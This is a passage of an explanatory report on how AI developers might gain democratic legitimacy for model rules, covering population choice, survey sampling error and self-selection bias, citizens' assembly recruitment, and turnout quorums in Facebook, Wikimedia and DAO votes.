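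They describe the situation as a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter gives up on it only after losing trust in the others. The hunters need assurance that the others will cooperate, but they don't need to be forced to, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by defecting whatever the others do. For AI, assurance means verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators can't give rivals that assurance when the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they use.

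Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and of national governments. Its independence and diversity are good reasons to believe what it reports. But setting the pace of AI development goes beyond reporting, and under the argument from authorisation it would require approval from far more people than could sit in the assembly.

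Landemore's August essay suggests a way to involve the public. A consultation through chatbots would produce a first draft, and online deliberation would improve it. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would then feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. She proposes the United Nations as convener. The result would have the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners cite.

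### Which population counts?

All of these arguments refer to "everyone", and a developer has to decide who that is. Political theorists often use one of two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, the people who should have a say are those the decision binds, as a law binds the people who must obey it.

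Users are the easiest population to contact, and the rules govern them in a practical sense, since a model may refuse their requests. But the rules can also affect people who have never used a chatbot. If an employer uses a model to screen job applications, for example, the model's rules could lead to an applicant being rejected. Applicants are arguably subjected to the rules as well as affected by them, because they can't opt out of the screening if they want the job.

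The all-affected principle covers the applicants, but it is hard to limit it to them. A rule about political questions could influence an election and so affect people who never use the model or apply for anything. Nobody can list the affected people before knowing which rules are under consideration, and choosing those rules is part of the decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count all affected actors as stakeholders, often including the public at large. They suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent people who lack the expertise to take part directly.

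The all-subjected principle gives a smaller population, but it is hard to apply to model rules because they are instructions to a model, and no member of the public has a duty to obey them. The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to apply it with his idea of "automatic authorities", systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The principle would then cover job applicants, and probably people who rely on chatbots for news, but not people who feel only distant economic effects.

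Neither principle picks out the citizens of one country, unless the model serves only that country. Beltoft and her co-authors discuss a publicly backed Danish model as such a case, and argue that a national project has a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. For a model with users worldwide, the main advantage of choosing one country is practical, because countries have electoral registers and established ways of making decisions.

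The choice of population can determine whether a vote passes. If 50 million people approve a rule, they are 5% of a billion users but only about 0.6% of the world's eight billion people. The vote would meet a 3% approval quorum if the quorum were based on users, but not if it were based on the world's population.

### Who has the authority to set the threshold?

If a developer wants users to choose both the eligible population and the quorum, it has to hold a vote, which needs an eligible population and a quorum of its own. An earlier vote to set those would need them too. A panel could choose them instead, but then someone has to decide how to select the panel. Elster makes this point about foundings, and Beltoft and colleagues call it the bootstrapping problem.

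Bachmann and colleagues say that the weight given to each group of stakeholders should itself be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. But the council would need members and a voting rule before it could begin. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council for the documents that guide AI models, which would also need both before it could begin.

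The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States in 1787, required every state legislature to agree to any change. The Philadelphia convention wrote a new constitution that year and declared that it would take effect among nine of the thirteen states once those nine ratified it. The convention had no authority under the Articles to lower the threshold, but Americans came to accept the constitution.

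Landemore makes a similar point about early democratic constitutions. Men wrote most of them without including women, but later generations kept them, built on them and corrected the exclusion over time. This should reassure a developer somewhat, provided that people can change the first threshold later. A quorum that only the developer can amend remains the developer's rule, however many people vote under it. Beltoft and colleagues don't think the problem makes the attempt pointless, but they want designers to be honest about who they are, what mandate they have and whom they answer to.

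Another option is for an institution that already has authority, such as a legislature, to set the threshold or write some of the rules. The legislature's own founding raises the same problem, but most of its citizens already accept it, while a new council would start without that acceptance.

### Does a private developer need a mandate?

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and according to acceptable values, has usually not addressed authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that right. A perfectly benevolent AI could therefore still cause a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power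 is rightful, so this is a theory of perceived legitimacy.

Abiri doubts that companies can supply the missing authority themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions, may make moderation less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A user vote with 60% turnout could have the same weakness if the developer alone wrote the question and chose the voters. Abiri recommends making AI rules in institutions that a society already recognises, giving reasons in forms people understand, and guaranteeing impartial review when someone objects.

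According to Abiri, Lazar argues that people who build automatic authorities owe the public an explanation with enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether they are being governed legitimately. For a public input process, this would mean publishing who took part, how the organisers counted their answers and why the developer rejected some of them.

Lazar and the philosopher Iason Gabriel are also among the 17 co-authors of *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). The paper criticises company-written model rules as often opaque and written with little public input, and proposes law as another source of rules. In a democracy, laws ideally come from public and accountable procedures that people already accept, so a model that follows them gains some of that legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues call following the law a lower bound. It would stop a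 model from committing fraud, but many questions about tone or political balance have no legal answer, and someone must still decide which country's law applies.

A developer could reply that it needs no mandate. It makes a product, people choose whether to use it, and the law limits what it may sell. Newspapers don't ask readers to vote on their editorial policy. On this view, public input is a kind of market research, and a turnout quorum makes no more sense for it than for a focus group. Putting the rules to a vote is also risky, since a majority of users might choose rules that treat a minority badly.

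Critics answer that the largest AI companies already do more than sell a product. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to decide how much harm society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Austin says legitimate governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Abiri similarly says that social media platforms were "too public to be fully private".

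The developer's reply is convincing for the default length of an answer, because a user who dislikes it can change the setting or switch to another model. It is weak for rules on screening job applicants, who didn't choose the model and can't switch. Even with 100% turnout, a vote among users wouldn't give those rules a mandate if the applicants couldn't vote.

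## When is a small sample enough?

A developer that uses votes to learn what people think may not need many of them. A thousand people can represent a billion quite accurately if the organiser chooses them at random and nearly all of them take part. Public input processes rarely meet those conditions, and adding more volunteers doesn't fix this.

### Why population size hardly matters

A survey's margin of error is how far its result is likely to be from the true figure for the whole population, purely because of who happened to be drawn. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is:

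margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people in favour and n is the number asked. If the organiser repeated the survey many times, about 95 samples in 100 would land within this distance of the truth. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters normally quote it for that case, as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, explains. For 1,000 people it is:

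1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √(1 − f), where f is the share of the population sampled, but this changes little unless f is large.

| People asked | Margin, population of 20,000 | Margin, population of 1 million | Margin, population of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
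| 100 | 9.8 points | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |

Statisticians like to compare random sampling to tasting soup. If the pot is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however big the pot is, and random selection serves the same purpose as stirring. When 60% of a population supports a rule, each person drawn at random has a 60% chance of being a supporter, whether the population is a million or a billion, so chance affects samples of the same size by about the same amount. Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations*, a textbook page, treats population size as irrelevant once the population is at least 20 times the sample.

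The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 people reduces it by only about one percentage point.

Whether 1,000 people are enough also depends on how close the result is to the threshold. If 60% of them support a rule, support in the population is probably between 57% and 63%, a clear majority. With 100 people, the range would be about 50% to 70%. If the rule needs two thirds and 65% of the 1,000 support it, the range is 62% to 68%, so the developer can't tell whether the rule has passed. The developer would need about 3,100 people to reduce the margin of error to the gap between 65% and two thirds.

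During the 2016 presidential campaign, American television networks used averages of recent polls to choose candidates for their main debates. Some candidates were only tenths of a percentage point apart, well within the margin of error, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research warned against using polls this way.

### Subgroups

The margin of error for a subgroup depends on how many people are in it. In a survey of 1,000 adults that includes 200 Hispanic people, the margin for that group is 6.9 points. AAPOR's *Measuring Sub-Group Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a state poll of 1,000 people, where the margin is 9 points for the 120 African American respondents and 22 points for the 20 Jewish respondents. It advises journalists to avoid reporting on groups smaller than 100 unless they have a compelling reason and have consulted a polling expert.

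OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec averaged only about 37 participants per country outside the United States. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random, the margin of error for a typical country would have been about 16 points. A developer that wanted a three-point margin in every country would need about 1,000 people in each, or 19,000 for the survey's 19 countries. A multiple majority is likewise only as reliable as the result in the smallest unit.

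The cut-off in Anthropic's exercise was also less precise than its three decimal places suggest. If 85% of people in each of the two opinion groups agreed with a statement, it would score 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, almost exactly the cut-off of 0.723. With about 70 votes in each group, the margin of error on that score would be about 0.10, even if the voters were a random sample. Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70 across all the statements, so many were close enough to the cut-off that chance could determine whether they went into the public constitution.

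### When more people make it worse

All these margins assume random selection. AAPOR says the margin of error doesn't apply to opt-in online surveys. It doesn't apply to an open vote either.

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign allowed a rare test of how wrong a large survey can be, because health authorities knew how many people had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per round, was 4 points off, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of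 11 rounds.

Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users and did not adjust for education. People with no more than a high school education were 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues think this explains only part of the error.

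Other surveys had similar errors. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The median error was 9.8 points across the 34 German surveys covered in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for errors of this kind:

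error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

In a vote on a proposed rule, f is the share of the population that votes. σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between voting and supporting the rule, and it is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to vote. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to vote, provided they answer honestly.

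A random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ² ÷ n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as the vote:

effective sample size ≈ (f ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ρ²

Take 668,872 voters out of one billion, roughly the turnout when Facebook put its policies to a user vote in 2012, and suppose that ρ is 0.005. Then f is about 0.000669, and:

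(0.000669 ÷ 0.999331) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 27

More than half a million votes would be about as accurate as a random sample of 27 people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.12 points, so the developer would be very confident in a figure that could easily be ten points out.

This ρ is an illustration, not a measurement of Facebook's voters. Meng found a correlation of about this size in 2016 polling on support for Donald Trump, by comparing the polls with the election result. Nobody can calculate ρ from the Facebook votes alone, because they contain no information about people who didn't vote.

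ρ is easier to interpret as a difference in turnout. If users are evenly split, a ρ of 0.005 means that supporters are about one and a half times as likely to vote as opponents, which is plausible if one side has a better campaign. The table gives other values for the same 668,872 voters.

| ρ | Supporters' turnout compared with opponents' | Support in the vote if users are evenly split | Effective sample size |
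|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.08 times | 51.9% | 669 |
| 0.002 | 1.17 times | 53.9% | 167 |
| 0.005 | 1.48 times | 59.7% | 27 |
| 0.01 | 2.26 times | 69.3% | 7 |

Higher turnout helps. With ρ at 0.005, the vote would be as informative as a random sample of 1,000 people if 2.4% of users (24 million) took part. With ρ at 0.02, 29% would have to take part. The developer therefore can't derive a turnout quorum from the argument from evidence, because the right number depends on the correlation ρ, which the developer doesn't know when it sets the rules.

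A small group of volunteers has the same bias as a large one. If supporters are one and a half times as likely as opponents to join, an evenly split population will produce a panel with about 60% support, whether the panel has 1,000 members or a million. The Ipsos panel did better than the Facebook survey because of how Ipsos recruited it.

### How many people accept an invitation to an assembly

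Citizens' assemblies start with a random draw, but most of the people drawn say no or never reply. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2% to 5%. This creates non-response bias if the people who accept differ from those who don't.

Six House of Commons committees set up Climate Assembly UK to discuss how to reach net zero emissions. In November 2019 it sent letters to 30,000 households, 80% of them picked at random from the whole country and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people usually reply. The assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, gives 1,748 positive responses, a rate of 5.8%, and puts the normal range for the UK at 3% to 7%. The organisers selected 110 people, of whom 108 came to the first weekend and 103 to the last.

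The response rate is lower when measured per eligible person instead of per letter. Anyone aged 16 or over in a household could volunteer. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate that the letters reached 60,000 eligible people, of whom 2.9% volunteered. Both rates are correct, so an organiser that publishes one has to say which denominator it used.

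*Expert hearings in mini-publics* describes a Finnish mini-public on pandemic policy whose organisers sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents. Only 261 filled in the recruitment survey, 163 of them volunteered, 80 confirmed and 74 turned up, or 1.2% of those invited.

### What quotas correct and what they leave

Organisers deal with non-response by using quotas to select the final panel from the volunteers. For a panel of 40, they might require between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and region. Software then looks for a panel that meets all the limits.

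Quotas work fairly well for the traits they cover. Without them, more privileged volunteers tend to fill the seats. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* finds that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no stratified selection or reserved seats, more often held white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

Quotas make selection less fair to individuals. If many graduates volunteer, each graduate must have a lower chance of selection than other volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues found that older selection software made this inequality much worse than necessary. In nine of ten real assemblies, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, typically those with several over-represented traits. Their replacement software raised the lowest chance in each assembly to between 26% and 65% of what it would be if all volunteers had an equal chance. These unequal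 chances matter for anyone who justifies a panel by saying that everyone had a fair opportunity to join it.

Climate Assembly UK used six demographic quotas and a seventh for concern about climate change, which the organisers compared with a national poll. A few rows from its published comparison show how closely the assembly matched the population.

| Trait | UK population | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
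| Aged 60 or over | 29.4% | 26.9% |
| Highest of three education bands | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| Very concerned about climate change | 52% | 49.1% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 14.8% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 2.8% |

The organisers deliberately selected a few extra people from the two least concerned groups combined, but only three members were "not at all concerned" because too few such people had volunteered. The group's proportional share of the panel was 6.5 seats, and the pool that Flanigan and colleagues analysed included just four people who gave that answer. The researchers say the organisers should have sent many more invitations. None of the respondents for a smaller British climate jury were "not at all concerned", according to *Details of jury recruitment*. Graduates also made up 47% of that jury, against 34% nationally, despite efforts to recruit people with fewer qualifications.

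Most assemblies have no quota for attitudes. Suppose a population is evenly split between AI enthusiasts and people who are wary of AI, and that 6% of the enthusiasts accept an invitation but only 3% of the wary do. Two thirds of the volunteers will be enthusiasts. If that share is the same among men and women, young and old, balancing the panel by sex and age will not change it.

*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tests this with concern about climate change. Adding political party to the demographic quotas barely improved how well panels represented people's level of concern, while a quota on concern itself reduced the error substantially. More sophisticated statistical methods don't solve this problem. The 2020 method by Flanigan and colleagues estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and gives the less likely ones a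 better chance of selection, but it assumes that this likelihood depends only on traits the organiser has recorded.

Few organisers would think to record some of the differences that remain. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that people who accepted a standard invitation to an Austrian assembly were unrepresentative in their locus of control, meaning how far they believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Interest in politics is a more obvious difference. An analysis of Irish assemblies cited in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* found that participants tended to be more politically engaged or less satisfied with government policy.

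### What this means for AI panels

Developers have mostly recruited from online survey panels, so participants have volunteered twice, first for the panel and then for the study. An assembly starts with a random list of addresses, so its organisers at least know whom they failed to reach. Quotas on age, sex and region are useful in both cases, but the American vaccine surveys show the risk of relying on them. After weighting, the Census Bureau's sample matched the population on education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high.

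Language requirements and screening cause a different problem, because they give some people no chance of taking part. The resulting error is the share of people excluded multiplied by the difference in opinion between those included and those excluded. Suppose only 40% of adults are familiar enough with generative AI to pass a screening question. If 70% of them support a rule and 50% of other adults do, true support is 58%, but the survey will show 70%. Surveying ten times as many people who pass the screening would not reduce this error, but it would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

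Anthropic screened everyone, but it could have let all the participants vote and screened only those who wanted to write statements, because clicking "agree" takes less knowledge than drafting a rule. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English probably skewed its sample most in countries where mainly well-educated people know English. Translation would help, though not always enough. OpenAI reports that a grant team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing group discussions because speech recognition handled languages such as Tagalog badly.

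Recruitment bias matters less when the majority is larger. If 75% of a panel supports a rule, the population could be evenly split only if supporters were three times as likely as opponents to end up on the panel. For 95% support, they would have to be 19 times as likely, but for 55%, only about 1.2 times. The most popular clauses in Konya and colleagues' guidelines would therefore probably have majority support even if the recruitment was quite biased. A narrow majority on a volunteer panel is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

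### What to publish instead of turnout

A developer that invites people at random should publish the response rate, with its denominator. If it recruits from a volunteer panel instead, it can report how many people started, how many failed each screening question and how many finished.

Completion rates should be broken down by group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout in 25 American and Canadian assemblies and finds that some groups leave more often than others, so a panel that met its quotas on the first day may not meet them on the last. An overall completion rate of 90% would hide this if most of those who left were, say, people without degrees.

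The most informative measure is how closely participants match the population on questions where the population's answers are known. Climate Assembly UK's comparison is a good model because it includes an attitude as well as demographics. Many assemblies, including those in Ireland and France, collected no data on attitudes at the start, so outsiders can't check whether members' views matched the public's. A developer could ask participants a few questions about AI from a high-quality random survey, such as whether they use chatbots and whether they are more hopeful or more worried, and publish both sets of answers.

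It could then test whether the gap changes the outcome. Suppose 60% of participants are hopeful about AI, compared with 40% of the population, and a proposed rule has the support of 80% of the hopeful and 40% of the worried. Support on the panel is 64%. Reweighted to match the population, it is:

(40% × 80%) + (60% × 40%) = 56%

The rule keeps its majority but would fail a 60% threshold that it had seemed to pass. Reweighting widens the margin of error and can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Pollsters sometimes attach a "credibility interval" to results from volunteer panels, but AAPOR urges caution with these intervals because they depend on assumptions that may be hard to check. A developer that publishes one should list those assumptions next to it.

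## What happened when online platforms set turnout thresholds?

A developer could let all its users vote instead of recruiting a panel. Facebook did this with its terms of use three times between 2009 and 2012, under a rule that made the result binding only if more than 30% of active users took part. Turnout never reached 0.5%. Facebook adopted its new terms all three times, although nearly nine in ten voters opposed them in two of the votes.

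### Facebook's three votes

Facebook adopted the rule after users revolted against a change to its terms in February 2009. The blog Consumerist claimed that the new terms gave the company complete control over users' photos and videos, even after people had closed their accounts. Facebook went back to the old terms after EPIC, an American privacy group, threatened to file a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). Later that month Facebook (2009) published replacement documents and promised a vote on them. Future changes would also go to a vote if 7,000 users commented. The process did not cover decisions about products.

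In April 2009, more than 600,000 of Facebook's 200 million users voted, and 74.4% of them chose the new documents. The vote would have bound the company only if 30% of users had taken part, about 100 times the actual turnout, but Facebook followed the result anyway. ABC News reported that Facebook would consider lowering the threshold for future votes.

It had not done so by 2012, when the next vote took place. The Austrian law student Max Schrems and his campaign, Europe versus Facebook, had urged users to comment on a new set of changes, one of which allowed Facebook to keep some advertising data for longer than 180 days. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) counted 10,500 comments on the English version of the data policy and 30,000 on the German one. Facebook adopted the new documents, although 297,883 of the 342,632 people who voted in June wanted to keep the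 old ones, according to the company's statement in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

That November Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, arguing that the system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012). The proposal would also loosen limits on who could send users private messages and let Facebook combine its data with that of companies it owned, such as Instagram. Users could only accept or reject the whole package, and they voted against it by 589,141 to 79,731. EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy had asked Facebook to withdraw the proposal, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012). Facebook adopted it the day after voting closed and held no more votes.

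| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Share for the new terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% | New terms adopted |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 13% | New terms adopted |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | Over 300 million | 12% | New terms adopted |

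### Whom a missed quorum favours

When a referendum misses its turnout quorum, the law usually stays as it is, so people who want a change have to get enough voters to take part. Under Facebook's rule, a missed quorum made the vote advisory and left the decision to the company, which had proposed the change. Users who wanted to keep the old terms therefore had to get 30% of all users to vote and win a majority of those votes.

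Under the usual default, which keeps the existing rules when turnout falls below the threshold, the new terms would have failed all three times, even in 2009, when three quarters of the voters wanted them. Facebook's default allowed the company, which had proposed the terms, to adopt them each time turnout fell below 30%.

The default also changes who gains from low turnout. When a referendum has a quorum, opponents of a change can gain by not voting. At Facebook, low turnout favoured the new terms, which the company had written itself. It also decided how widely to advertise the vote.

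As Facebook grew, it became easier for users to trigger a vote but harder to reach the quorum. Triggering a vote took a fixed 7,000 comments, equal to one user in 25,000 in early 2009 and about one in 143,000 by the end of 2012. The quorum was a percentage of users, so it rose from 52.5 million people when Facebook announced it, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?*, to more than 300 million in the last vote.

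### Could 30% of users ever have voted?

Before the first vote, five computer scientists at Cambridge objected that Facebook had given no justification for the 30% threshold and that the figure was probably unrealistic. In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) called the scheme "democracy theatre". They pointed out that Facebook could affect turnout, because it ran and promoted the ballot, and the number of votes required, because it decided who counted as "active".

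The quorum depended heavily on the definition of an active user. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) calculated a quorum of 253.5 million from the 845 million monthly users in Facebook's stock market filing. The 900 million users mentioned in Facebook's announcement would give a quorum of 270 million. The difference of 16.5 million people is almost 50 times the number who voted.

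In a statement in Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009), Facebook defended its efforts to get users to vote, which included translating the documents, putting a message on their home pages and running advertisements and videos. MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009) reports 60 million impressions from the advertising alone, which is about 100 for every vote cast.

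People disagreed about how hard Facebook tried to publicise the June 2012 vote. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, said the company had given extensive notice through news feeds and advertisements. The day before voting closed, Schaeffer (2012) wrote in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, that Facebook was notifying only the two million or so people who followed its Site Governance page. If so, turnout would have been about 0.2% even if all of them had voted. Schaeffer concluded that "Facebook has designed this outcome".

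For the December vote, Facebook also sent emails, and the number of votes nearly doubled. The emails may have helped, but users may also have cared more about losing the right to vote. Turnout still needed to be more than 400 times higher to meet the threshold.

Even users who knew about the votes had reasons to skip them. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* estimated that comparing the old and new documents in 2009 took an hour. In June 2012 the new text was 37,000 characters long, and Schaeffer complained that voters had to compare the versions themselves. Anyone who read the documents also knew that Facebook could ignore the result.

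It is hard to show that Facebook chose a 30% turnout threshold in 2009 because users could not reach it. The company had never held such a vote, and it used its own advertising space to promote this one. Inexperience doesn't explain why Facebook kept the threshold in 2012. By then, it knew that turnout in its first vote had been about a hundredth of the threshold, and its user base had more than quadrupled.

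Schrage also argued that users had better ways of being heard. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage wrote that the company had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. American and Irish regulators were also auditing its privacy practices by then, a form of accountability it had lacked in 2009. After the final vote, Schrage wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that comments had led Facebook to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with its affiliates. Such comments can improve a text, but they can't stop the company from adopting it.

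Facebook also had a reasonable case for not treating the December result as the view of a billion people. Evenly split users could have produced the same result if opponents were 7.4 times as likely to vote as supporters, which is possible when privacy campaigners are urging people to vote. However, Facebook had accepted a 0.3% turnout in 2009, when the voters agreed with the company.

### Wikimedia's 2% quorum

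The Wikimedia Foundation is the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. In 2024 its volunteers voted on a Movement Charter that would have given some of the Foundation's powers, including decisions about how to distribute money, to a new Global Council. The charter needed approval from individual contributors, affiliates (national chapters and other recognised organisations) and the Foundation's board. The thresholds come from the Movement Charter Drafting Committee's *Movement Charter/Supplementary Document/Ratification Methodology*.

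| Group | What ratification required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 55% in favour and 2% turnout, or 2,346 voters | 73.3% in favour, 2,451 voters |
| Affiliates | 55% in favour and half of those eligible taking part | 83.8% in favour, 129 voters |
| Foundation board | More than half in favour | Voted against |

The charter failed because of the board. The organisers had picked a quorum that volunteers could reach, but the Foundation still kept its powers.

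The vote only narrowly met the individual quorum, despite 73% support. The electoral commission's announcement, quoted on the Wikimedia mailing list by a contributor who signs as Chris, gives 1,710 votes in favour, 623 against and 113 neutral. The commission excluded the neutral votes when it calculated the majority but counted them towards the quorum. Without them, the total would have been 2,333, 13 short of the quorum. About 100 opponents could also have made the vote invalid by not voting.

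Meeting the quorum didn't settle the argument about turnout either. Victoria Doronina, one of the Foundation's trustees, complained that the minimum was only 2% of eligible voters and that nobody knew how many voters belonged to affiliates. She accused the affiliates of attempting a power grab (quoted in Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe, 2024, *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter; Wikimedia Foundation opposes ratification*). Her complaint has some force, since only 1.5% of the 117,275 eligible contributors voted in favour. But 2% was the agreed minimum, and the people who met it could fairly expect the other side to accept it.

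The board's official reasons were not about turnout. *Wikimedia Movement Charter ratification vote underway* (Smallbones and HaeB, 2024) reports that the board's two representatives to the drafting committee recommended rejection while voting was still open, because they thought the costs and risks outweighed the benefits. The full board voted on 8 July, a day before the ballot closed and ten days before the commission announced the results, so a higher turnout or a larger majority could not have influenced its decision.

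The vote still had some use as advice. Tymkiv (2024), in *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*, promised on the board's behalf that voters' comments would help shape three joint experiments in the areas the council would have covered. Chris read the result as rejecting the idea that the Foundation should be solely responsible for anything in the movement.

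Both Facebook and the Wikimedia Foundation could overrule their voters. Wikimedia disclosed its board's veto in the rules before anyone voted, whereas Facebook offered users a binding vote only if they met a turnout threshold that they had almost no chance of reaching.

### Quorums counted in tokens

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, manage software and money through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members usually get one vote for each token they hold, and they can buy and sell tokens. Many members let a delegate vote for them.

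Few eligible voters take part in votes held by decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of the field, puts participation at 1% to 2% of eligible voters in the latest votes that researchers had analysed. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs and found a median turnout of 4.3%, measured as a share of all tokens rather than all voters.

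The quorums in these organisations rarely ensure broad participation. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many delegates it would take to reach the quorum in 38 of the 54 organisations, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11 organisations, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass unless more members delegated their tokens. They caution that a delegate who can meet the quorum alone does not necessarily control the outcome, because a proposal may still need a majority.

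An approval quorum has the same weakness when some voters hold far more votes than others. Compound, a lending service, requires a majority plus 400,000 votes in favour, which is 4% of all its tokens. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) reports that proposals needed an average of only 2.84 voters.

High quorums can also be hard to lower. The first vote at Uniswap, a token exchange, was on a proposal to lower its quorum. The proposal failed because it got too few votes to meet the existing quorum, according to Other Internet's *Tracking the Rise of Interest Representation in Uniswap Governance*.

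ArbitrumDAO, which governs a group of blockchains, lowered its quorum while voters could still meet it. Changes to its constitution originally needed 5% of all votable tokens, and a 2025 proposal on the voting site Tally reduced this to 4.5%. But the number of votable tokens kept growing while the number delegated stayed about the same. According to a later proposal on Goverland, another voting site, the quorum would soon exceed the active votes and bring the organisation to a standstill.

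In February 2026 its members agreed to base the quorum on delegated tokens instead. *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* sets the new quorum for constitutional changes at half of all delegated tokens, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. With 348.6 million delegated at the time, the quorum fell from about 219 million to 174 million. Only votes in favour and abstentions count towards it, so voting against a proposal can't help it reach the quorum.

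Tally's *DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) records 247.9 million votes on the change, nearly all in favour. Turnout was about 5% of votable tokens, or 71% of delegated ones. The new denominator, delegated tokens, makes the same participation look much higher, although it does reflect the votes that are actually available.

One participant in the forum debate calculated that 13 delegates could together meet the new constitutional quorum, and worried that smaller delegates would stop bothering to vote. A supporter answered that apathy was the bigger danger, because a high quorum wasted people's time whenever the organisation needed an upgrade. Both concerns are reasonable, and setting a single threshold can't resolve them when a few delegates hold most of the votes.

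### A vote among hundreds of millions of AI users

If a developer with 500 million users held a vote on its model rules, between about 200,000 and 1.5 million people would take part at Facebook's turnout rates. A 30% quorum would require 150 million. Even Wikimedia's 2% would require 10 million, about 15 times the number who voted in Facebook's largest ballot. Wikimedia's figure also comes from contributors to its projects, who are more involved than most chatbot users.

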